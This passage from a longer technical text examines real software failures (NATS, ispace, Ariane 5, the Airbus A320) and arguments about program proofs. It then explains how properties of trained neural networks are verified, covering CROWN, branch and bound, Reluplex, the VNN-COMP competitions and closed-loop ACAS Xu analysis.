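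No valid stretch of UK route lay between the entry point and this false exit. The software raised a critical exception and took itself out of service. The backup ran the same software on the same flight plan and also stopped.

The code assumed that a place with a matching name was the right one. The rule for handling errors was a more serious mistake, because it made the system stop processing all flight plans when it should have set aside only the bad one. Stopping kept a garbled route from reaching controllers, and NATS (2023) reports that safety was maintained throughout. The CAA's *Aviation regulator publishes independent review into August 2023 NATS flight planning system failure* puts the number of passengers affected at over 700,000.

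The failure came mainly from a wrong specification. A better one would require that, for every flight plan it receives, the software either extracts the UK part or passes the plan to a person, and then continues with the next. Anyone trying to prove that the software did this would have been stopped by the critical exception. A test with duplicate names in the right positions would also have exposed the problem, but somebody would have had to think of it.

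### ispace: a correct reading that the software rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The software estimated the lander's altitude and compared the estimate with readings from a laser rangefinder. The engineers had added a filter that rejected any reading too far from the estimate, to guard against a broken sensor.

When the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose just as sharply. The reading was correct, but the filter treated it as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's data from then on, so nothing could correct the altitude estimate. ispace (2023) found that the estimate had reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. The lander kept descending at less than 1 m/s, a speed at which it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the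 ground, but it ran out of fuel first and fell.

The filter treated a large disagreement as a sign of a broken sensor, which is a reasonable assumption over gentle terrain. However, ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately reproduce the ground along the new route. Simulating the descent over the actual crater rim could have exposed the problem. The environment had again changed, and a proof that the filter rejected large jumps would have succeeded without revealing the problem.

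### Airbus A320: data that changed in memory

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from the crew. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident investigators' records. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA. The pitch-down probably happened during a switch between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

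Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one type of this computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Earlier software versions on the same hardware were not affected. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how radiation can change stored data. A high-energy particle hits a chip and flips one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the chip holds the number 3 and the flipped bit is worth 4,096, the number becomes 4,099. In the braking code, one flipped bit could turn a distance of 10 m into 42 m, and the robot would accelerate towards the obstacle. Every line of the code would still be correct, but an ordinary proof about source code assumes that a variable keeps its value until the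 program changes it.

Software can protect against flipped bits, so a hardware fault may affect only one software version. Daniels, who helped write aviation's main software standard, worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. His team stored three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind and without a cross-check by the other computer, but he writes that outsiders can only guess until investigators publish more.

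NTSB Reports mentions "a concern with ELAC software design" only as a possible contributing factor, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, describes a malfunction of the computer the same way. If Airbus is right about radiation, a hardware fault set off the event and a weakness in the software design let that fault affect the elevators. Deliberately flipping bits while testing the new version might have revealed that weakness.

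### What a proof would have shown

The table covers what would have happened if someone had tried to prove each program correct against the specification then in force. The specifications are mostly unpublished, so the last column relies partly on what investigators reported about the intended behaviour.

| Failure | Closest cause | Likely result of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins | Implementation error | Fails, if the specification required the stored turn |
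| Ariane 5 | Changed environment, plus a wrong shutdown rule | Succeeds for the range of values on Ariane 4 |
| UK flight plans | Wrong specification | Succeeds, if the specification told the software to stop after such an error |
| ispace | Changed environment | Succeeds, because the filter worked as designed |
| Airbus A320 | Hardware fault, perhaps with too little software protection | Says nothing about flipped bits |

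A proof might have helped indirectly in some of the other cases, because somebody has to write down the assumptions before a prover can use them. An engineer who read "The horizontal value never exceeds 32,767" beside the trajectory of a faster rocket would have had much more reason to doubt it. But engineers might not have compared the two, since the Ariane partners had chosen to leave the trajectory out of the specification.

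### The argument that nobody reads program proofs

Some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that program proofs have a problem more fundamental than a few bad specifications. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an early version of this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979).

They started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A written proof isn't enough, because published proofs often contain mistakes. Confidence grows as other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Program proofs, they argued, are far too long and dull for anyone to treat this way. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the 20,000 lines, so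 people can't come to trust the proof as they would trust a theorem. They added that real specifications are long and keep changing, so success with small algorithms is little evidence that the method will work for large systems.

The usual reply is that a machine can check a proof however boring it is. People then need to trust the checker, but it is a single program that many people examine and use on thousands of proofs, so it does go through a social process. The experiments with language models relied on such checkers. The Airbus A340 analysis shows that automatic methods can handle large programs, at least for a limited class of errors.

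The reply is much weaker for specifications, which people still have to read. Ariane 5 is an example of what De Millo and colleagues feared. The reasons for leaving three variables unprotected were not in the source code, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the volume of documents had hidden the decision from outside reviewers. The board recommended bringing in people from outside the project and having reviewers examine the substance of arguments "rather than check that verifications have been made".

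### The argument from models

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm from 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising Moon. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every program relies on a model, a simplified description of the world it deals with.
2. Every model leaves things out, since a description that left out nothing would be useless.
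3. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and both use the terms of the model.
4. The program's outputs have their effects in the real world, including the parts that the model leaves out.

A proof of correctness therefore can't show that a program will do what people want. The ispace filter is a close example, because rejecting a sudden jump in altitude is correct in a model without a 3 km cliff.

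Formal-methods researchers can accept all four premises. They reply that a proof makes the model explicit, so someone who moves the software to a new rocket or landing site can check each assumption. The Ariane Board similarly recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives.

This answers Smith only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. A list would not have helped with the Moon if nobody had thought to include it. But tests and simulations also leave things out, as ispace's did, and so do sets of training examples. Smith's argument is therefore not a reason to prefer any of them to proof.

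### The argument from physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave. He distinguished a program as text, which is an abstract object like a formula, from a program loaded into a computer, where it causes physical changes. Logic can establish conclusions about the text with certainty, but what a physical machine will do is an empirical question, and observation can only make an answer more or less probable.

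Ten computer scientists protested in the same journal that Fetzer was attacking a claim their field did not make. Structural engineers also calculate with idealised steel, and their calculations are useful even though real steel can have cracks. That seems a fair defence of proof as a method, though Fetzer's warning still applies to anyone who takes "proved correct" to mean that the aircraft can't malfunction.

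Researchers can also extend a proof to cover the compiler and the processor design, or include faults in the model. For the three-copy scheme on the A380, they could prove that the program recovers the right value after any single flipped bit. The proof would depend on the physical assumption that particles do not damage two copies before the program repairs the first. As Fetzer would point out, support for that assumption has to come from measurements rather than logic.

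### Finding the fault afterwards

Explicit code did have a clear advantage after something went wrong, because investigators could trace the cause. The Ariane Board started work on 13 June 1996 and finished its report on 19 July. Searchers had recovered both inertial units near the launch site, and the units' memory held a record of the error. The Board found the unprotected conversion in the source code. Investigators then ran the software with the trajectory of the actual flight and reproduced the failure. These findings allowed the Board to make a specific first recommendation, which was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off.

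NATS published its preliminary report a week after the flight-plan failure, and ispace announced its findings a month after the crash. Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage* describes how NATS could add a filter for the kind of flight plan that had caused the failure while it waited for the manufacturer to change the software.

Some of this would work just as well for a trained network. Investigators could feed the recorded inputs into the frozen network and reproduce the bad output. Airlines could return to an earlier set of weights, much as they returned to the A320's earlier software. But finding out why the output was wrong would usually be harder. On Ariane 5, investigators could trace the failure from the nozzles to one conversion, and then to a mistaken assumption about horizontal velocity. A network usually has no single weight that represents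 such an assumption. Engineers can retrain it with better examples, but retraining may also change its outputs in situations unrelated to the accident.

Even with explicit code, finding one fault doesn't mean finding all the related ones. In June 2019, the FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin CE-19-10* (2019) warned that the same Rockwell Collins systems could also turn the wrong way after a crew deleted a waypoint. A month later, the FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin CE-19-14* (2019) reported this fault in another Rockwell Collins product line. In the A320 case, Airbus could tell airlines within a month which software version to remove, and the replacement took about three hours of work per aircraft. Airbus has not publicly identified the faulty part of L104.

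## How properties of a trained network are proved

A trained network is a fixed formula, so people can prove limits on its output even if nobody can explain what any particular weight is for.

To specify a property, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a condition on the output. The network has the property if the condition holds for every input in X. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers usually check whether X contains a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If a verifier finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property is proved.

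For a collision-avoidance network, X might be every encounter in which the intruder's distance, angle and speed fall within certain ranges. Images are harder, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a pedestrian. Researchers usually take one picture and let X be every image that differs from it by at most a tiny amount in each pixel. If the network's answer is the same for every image in X, the network is locally robust around that picture.

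### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with one input `x`, which lies between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

`y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)`

The claim is that `y` never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method, interval bounds, applies Astrée's kind of range analysis to the network one layer at a time. Here the first unit, `ReLU(x)`, lies between 0 and 1. The second unit receives `x − 0.5`, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on `y` is the largest value of the first unit minus the smallest value of the second, which is 1 − 0 = 1. This is more than 0.6, so the proof attempt fails.

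The bound is true but too loose, because the intervals don't record that both units take the same `x`. For `y` to reach 1, `x` would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second, which is impossible.

Splitting the problem at `x` = 0.5, where the second unit switches on, removes the difficulty:

```
x from 0 to 0.5:   second unit off   y = x                 at most 0.5
x from 0.5 to 1:   both units on     y = x - (x - 0.5)     exactly 0.5
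```

The maximum is 0.5, so the claim is true. In each case the network's output is a straight line, and in the second case `x` cancels.

A verifier could also split the range of `x` and use interval bounds on each piece, but that takes more pieces. For a piece from `a` to `b` in the upper half, the interval bound is `b − (a − 0.5)`, or 0.5 plus the width of the piece. Pieces of width 0.1 are just narrow enough to prove the claim, so the upper half needs five. If the claim were that `y` never exceeds 0.5, no finite number of pieces would be enough.

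Interval bounds are sound but not complete, since they left a true property unsettled here before the split.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

Interval bounds get looser with every layer, and over ten layers the error can become very large. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One unit adds the inputs, another subtracts the second from the first, and the next layer adds the two results. The output is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4, a range twice as wide.

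A method called CROWN avoids much of this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a unit's input `z` can range from a negative number `l` to a positive number `u`. Then

`s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)`

where the slope `s` can be any number from 0 to 1. Straight lines can be multiplied by weights and added together, so the verifier ends up with a bound on the output that is a straight-line formula in the original inputs, and terms that ought to cancel do cancel.

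In the example, the lower line for the second unit gives `y ≤ x − s(x − 0.5)`. The right-hand side is largest at `x` = 1, where it equals `1 − 0.5s`. With `s` = 0 the bound is 1, no better than before. With `s` = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the claim without any splitting. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is similar to the procedure that trains networks. The method stays sound even if the search finds poor slopes, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

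This method gives too loose a bound for a slightly different network. For `y = ReLU(x − 0.25) − ReLU(x − 0.5)`, the true maximum is 0.25. The upper line for the first unit is `0.75x`, and the best slope for the second is 0.75, which together give an upper bound of 0.375. A verifier that relied on these lines alone could not prove that `y` stays below 0.3 and would return "unknown".

### Branch and bound

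Branch and bound alternates between calculating bounds and splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they don't settle whether the property holds, the verifier picks a unit that could be either on or off, makes one subproblem for each possibility, and calculates bounds again. It drops every subproblem that the new bounds settle and splits the rest further.

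For the network where the straight-line bounds failed, splitting on the second unit is enough to prove that `y` stays below 0.3. If the second unit is off, `x` is at most 0.5, the first unit's upper line becomes `0.5x`, and `y` is at most 0.25. If the second unit is on, the first is also on, and `y` is exactly 0.25.

If the verifier keeps splitting, it eventually fixes the state of every unit. The network is then linear, and standard methods give an exact answer, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the arithmetic is exact. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a ReLU network has no loops and only finitely many on-off combinations. However, a complete verifier may take far too long.

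If a network has only a few inputs, verifiers often divide the input ranges instead of splitting on units, as with the pieces of width 0.1.

### Solvers based on logic and on integer programming

Some verifiers use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines a search over true-or-false choices, here whether each unit is on or off, with a solver for arithmetic. The search proposes states for some units, and the arithmetic solver checks whether any input could produce them. In the first example, no input can turn the first unit off and the second on, because `x` would have to be both at most 0 and above 0.5. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, records impossible combinations like this one so that it never explores them again. In a large network, recording one such combination can rule out many cases.

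Integer programming expresses the same choices as numbers. For a unit with input `z` between `l` and `u` and output `v`, the verifier adds a variable `a` that must be 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

```
v >= 0        v <= u*a
v >= z        v <= z - l*(1 - a)
```

The inequalities force `v` to be 0 if `a` is 0 and to equal `z` if `a` is 1. The verifier can then use a commercial optimiser to find the largest possible output of the whole network. These optimisers also use branch and bound internally, so the approaches overlap a good deal. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses straight-line bounds with branch and bound for most networks and adds integer programming for smaller ones.

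### Up to 2³⁰⁰ cases

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units. If every unit could be on or off independently, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all.

Most of these combinations can't occur. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, each of which switches along a flat boundary in the space of five inputs. Fifty such boundaries divide the space into at most about 2.4 million regions, whereas 50 independent switches would have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Later layers divide the regions further, but having few inputs still greatly reduces the number of possible combinations. Good bounds also reduce the number of cases to check, because a unit whose input is always positive or always negative within X needs no split.

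However, no known method avoids the explosion in every case. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a verifier could solve 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the hard logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "A or not-B or C".

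The translation into a network represents true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "A or not-B or C" fails only if A and C are 0 and B is 1. The unit `ReLU(B − A − C)` outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven combinations. The network adds up one such unit for each clause. Fractional inputs could make all these units output 0 even when no true-or-false assignment satisfies every clause, so the network also adds `x − ReLU(2x − 1)` for each input `x`. For `x` between 0 and 1, this term is zero only if `x` is 0 or 1.

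The network's output is zero exactly when the inputs are all true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Proving that the output is always above zero therefore means proving that the clauses can't all be satisfied, so a complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every 3-SAT problem fast. Every known method for 3-SAT takes exponential time on the hardest problems, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

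NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to verify the networks that engineers train. A single run of the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, even if finding it takes years.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer from the ACAS Xu project, built Reluplex as an SMT solver. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, the classic method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only if repeated corrections fail, so many units never need a split.

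The team tried Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have six layers of 50 units each. Their outputs are costs, so the lowest one decides the advisory. The ten properties, without their exact numerical ranges, are:

1. If the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the most costly advisory.
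3. If the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the drone, the advisory is not "clear of conflict".
4. If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the drone, the advisory is not "clear of conflict".
5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn.
6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict".
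7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn.
8. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the advisory is either "clear of conflict" or another weak left.
9. If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is a strong left turn even though the previous one was a weak right.
10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict". (This resembles property 6 but concerns a different network and different ranges.)

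An engineer might write requirements like these for hand-written code. Each covers a continuous range of encounters, which is an advantage over comparing a network with the table, since that comparison checks only the table's grid points.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition uses the same networks and properties. Its 186 queries cover the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other properties on one network, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

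In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT, a French verifier based on abstract interpretation, took between one and three seconds for each of the first 45. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017, but the methods have changed too. The leading tools now calculate bounds for thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

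A counterexample is more serious for some properties than for others. If a network breaks property 2, it gives its worst score to "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, so the drone turns needlessly. If a network breaks property 3, it may output "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is coming straight at the drone. In both cases the verifier supplies the exact distances, angles and speeds, which engineers can add to the training data or compare with the table. The proofs cover only single advisories, though, and a series of individually allowed advisories can still end in a collision.

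### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have held the verification competition every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool either proves the property, supplies a counterexample, or gives up. Most time limits are short because the queries in a benchmark normally share about six hours. When a query is left unsettled, it is often only because the tool reached a time limit of about 100 seconds.

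*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main part, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, which contained 3,373 queries about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the queries, or 94%. The two totals don't measure progress between the two years because the benchmarks changed.

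The results for individual benchmarks are more informative than the average. The table covers some of the 2026 benchmarks, in order of network size.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
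| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

α,β-CROWN failed on 209 queries in total, and 190 of these came from five image-classification benchmarks. One of the five consists of networks that researchers had specially trained to be easier to verify. Before the competition, they had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. For the worst network, the figure was 14%. The competition used 60 of the questions, chosen to include many difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

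The shares don't come from a representative sample of the queries an engineer would meet in practice. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed queries that basic CROWN could already prove, which makes the results look worse. But participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main part and can tune their tools to benchmarks that return every year, which could make the results look better.

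SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties in the time allowed, while the best tools proved all 139. It settled 46% of the queries over the whole main part.

### Wrong answers

In the competition, tools gain ten points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If the network's output violates the property, every tool that claimed a proof was wrong.

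Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with claims of a violation that came without a valid counterexample. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had one such result, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 settled queries, ahead of nearly all the older tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's language-model programming assistant, which wrote most of it.

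In 2025, most of the wrong answers came from SobolBox, which looks for a network's extreme outputs by sampling it at many points and may report that a property holds without proving it. It had 55 wrong answers under the strict rule for counterexamples and 437 under one that allowed tiny rounding errors. The ranking of tools below the top four also depended on which rule was used, because the same counterexample can succeed on one processor and fail on another.

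Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT seven. α,β-CROWN's single wrong answer was also on this benchmark. Another benchmark consists of 3-SAT problems with known answers, translated into networks much as described above. Four tools solved all 100, but SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, even though its bounding methods are sound in theory.

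The results on the small vision transformers need similar caution. A tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the next best tool reported 123. But the benchmark's developers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Anyone can check a counterexample, but when a verifier proves a property, it usually outputs only "unsat", short for "unsatisfiable", and people have to trust the tool. Provers such as Lean instead use a small checker to examine every step of a proof, no matter who wrote it. Some researchers have built network verifiers that produce checkable proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a good record in the competition is strong evidence that a verifier is reliable, but that evidence comes from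 testing.

### Does proof stop at a few thousand neurons?

Verification tools can now prove some properties of networks with millions of neurons. The VGGNet-16 image classifier has 138 million parameters and, by a count from its standard layer sizes, more than 13 million ReLU units. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGGNet-16 benchmark, and three other tools proved at least 15. The common claim that proof works only for networks with up to a few thousand neurons was reasonable when networks with 300 units could take days, but it is no longer true as a limit on size.

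These proofs are possible because the regions are small. If only a few pixels may change slightly, almost every unit stays on or stays off throughout X, and the verifier has to consider splits only for the rest. A benchmark called ReluSplitter makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that more units can switch, while the network still calculates exactly the same function.

Small networks can be harder to verify than large ones. The drone-controller benchmark lists only 275 parameters, but its properties require the controller to be stable over whole bands of possible states. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved the same 68 properties and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any. The small vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGGNet-16's parameters, but they use operations other than ReLU that are harder to enclose between straight lines. α,β-CROWN left well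 over a third of the queries about them unresolved.

The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark has artificial networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Its queries cover the entire input range, and five tools settled all 32. In another benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark puts an image-generating network in front of the controller, so a verifier can work with four numbers (the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent the surroundings) instead of every pixel. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

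Without such a device, proofs about vision cover very little. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 queries, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is less than a robot's camera moves when the robot drives over a small bump.

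Memory also limits how large a network can be verified. Calculating straight-line bounds requires holding the network's weights and large tables of slopes in the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single layer of 262,144 units, whose weights alone take up about 4 GB. They split the weights and the calculation between two processors, which reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB.

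On deeper networks, this method had to use interval bounds for some of the layers. The results were still sound, but in a six-layer network some bounds were off by more than 700, which makes them useless for most proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried dividing only the storage of the weights. This gave the same bounds as one processor and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

They also completed a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers with the weights stored in this way. This shows that the method works with branch and bound, but competition tools already prove properties of those classifiers on a single processor. Once branching starts, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes for individual units, which the method doesn't divide. Two processors are also far fewer than the thousands that companies use to train large models. Spreading the work over more processors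 would allow larger networks, but each additional unit that can switch may still double the number of cases.

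## What a proof about a trained network leaves out

A proof about a trained network shows that the network, treated as a formula, meets a written condition on a chosen set of inputs. To conclude that a vehicle is safe, people also need to know that the condition expresses what they care about, that the network's outputs stay safe once the vehicle acts on them, and that the onboard computer calculates what the verifier assumed it would.

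### Nobody has a formula for "pedestrian"

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers with physical meanings, so an engineer can express "the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer" as a few inequalities. A camera network takes pixel brightness values, and even a small grey image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 of them. Nobody knows a set of inequalities that picks out the images that contain a pedestrian or a runway. If somebody did, a programmer could use those inequalities directly, and there would be little reason to train a network.

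Most proofs about camera networks show local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer when an image is altered slightly. They don't show that the answer is correct. A network that misses the pedestrian in a photo and in every slightly altered copy is locally robust around that photo. A network that gives the same answer to every image is locally robust everywhere.

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build a verified track-follower for JetBot, a small robot kit with a camera. The team laid out a track of Lego road plates, took 385 photos from the robot, and marked the centre of the path in each. They trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to output that point's two coordinates. To keep the network small enough to verify, they shrank the photos and removed the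 colour.

A useful requirement would be that the point always lies on the track, but stating that requires a formula for where the track is in any possible image. The team settled for local robustness around a given photo:

`if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither coordinate changes by more than δ`

They trained one copy of the network normally and another with an extra loss term that penalized violations of this property. In the second run, the program searched near each photo for the alteration that violated the property most, then adjusted the weights to reduce the violation. The second copy satisfied the property far more often, but a low training penalty doesn't prove that the property holds, so the team turned to verifiers.

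α,β-CROWN was designed mainly for classifiers and needed modification before it could handle a network that outputs coordinates. Of the four other verifiers the team managed to install through a common interface, two did not support some of the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one returned "unknown". Another tool, NNV, calculated bounds for one of the photos. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the bounds on the ordinary network's horizontal coordinate ran from 9 to 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that change is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. The bounds for the specially trained copy were no tighter.

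Bukhari and colleagues took these bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. The bounds don't establish this, because NNV may have computed them too loosely. Verifiers have improved since 2024, but a better one would only tighten the bounds for the same property, which covers small changes to existing photos. The team concluded that such proofs offer no real guarantee for unseen data.

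They suggest labelling the left and right edges of the track as well as the centre, which would allow more interesting requirements, such as that the centre should lie between the two edges. A network that violated this requirement would obviously be wrong, but one that met it could still put all three points in the wrong place.

### Safe answers one at a time

Collision avoidance between aircraft doesn't have this problem, and the best verifiers have settled all the standard queries about the ACAS Xu networks. But each query concerns a single run of a network, and whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the input when a network runs again a second later. Engineers call the network, the aircraft and its surroundings together a closed loop.

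In Racetrack, a simple driving game, a neural network picks a vehicle's acceleration, and a C program moves the vehicle across a grid towards a goal and checks for crashes. These two parts can't be verified separately. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, point out that someone who analyses only the C program has to assume that the network might return any acceleration, including one that sends the vehicle into a wall. Someone who analyses only the network has to allow for every possible input and can't tell what any acceleration will do to the vehicle.

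Christakis and colleagues therefore connected two analysers. The program analyser calculates which positions and speeds can reach the network, the network analyser calculates which accelerations the network can return, and the exchange continues for up to 50 moves. Information can get lost in this exchange. If the network can return only move 1 or move 7, but the program analyser can store only a single range, it has to assume that moves 2 to 6 are possible too, and one of those may hit a wall. The team had to use an analyser that can store several separate ranges.

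They tested the method on 26 variants of the game. In one, the program could replace the network's choice with zero acceleration at any step. The analysers still proved that, from most starting squares, the vehicle reaches the goal without crashing. Each starting square needed its own analysis, which is practical on a small grid but not for aircraft that can approach each other from any direction at any speed.

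### Searching backwards from a collision

The ACAS Xu networks are easier to analyse starting from collisions, because two aircraft can be within 500 feet of each other in far fewer ways than they can be ten miles apart. Bak and Tran (2022) took this approach in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* to analyse all 45 networks in a closed loop.

The assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A real system would have to cope with slow pilots, noisy sensors and intruders that turn, but a system that fails under these ideal conditions can't be called safe under worse ones.

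The search works roughly like this:

```
take a small group of collision states and the advisory in force
repeat:
   calculate where both aircraft were one second earlier
   keep only the states in which a network would have
      given the advisory that leads to the collision
   if no states are left:
      this group can't be reached
   if the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart:
      a normal encounter can lead to this collision
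```

The networks advise only within 60,760 feet, so any encounter starts outside that distance. Under these assumptions, the aircraft's motion over one second is a linear calculation that can be reversed, so the step back in time is exact.

To check which advisory a network would have given, the program has to run the network, which it can't do for infinitely many positions. Bak and Tran therefore rounded the state to a grid with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and ran the network once per grid cell. The collision states then fell into 1,267,200 groups, the product of 4 divisions by position, 11 by the drone's speed, 12 by the intruder's speed, 240 by heading, 5 by previous advisory and 2 by kind of vertical motion.

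Rounding changes the system, so a collision found this way might not happen with the original networks. Bak and Tran replayed each collision they found without rounding. If the aircraft didn't collide in the replay, the researchers could make the grid finer and search again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the first ones also occurred in the replay. In one, the drone is too slow to get out of the way even though the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. Extending the range might fix that. In a more worrying case, a faster intruder comes up from behind while the drone is already moving away from its path. The two would miss each other without the network's advice, but the network turns the drone back into the path and they collide.

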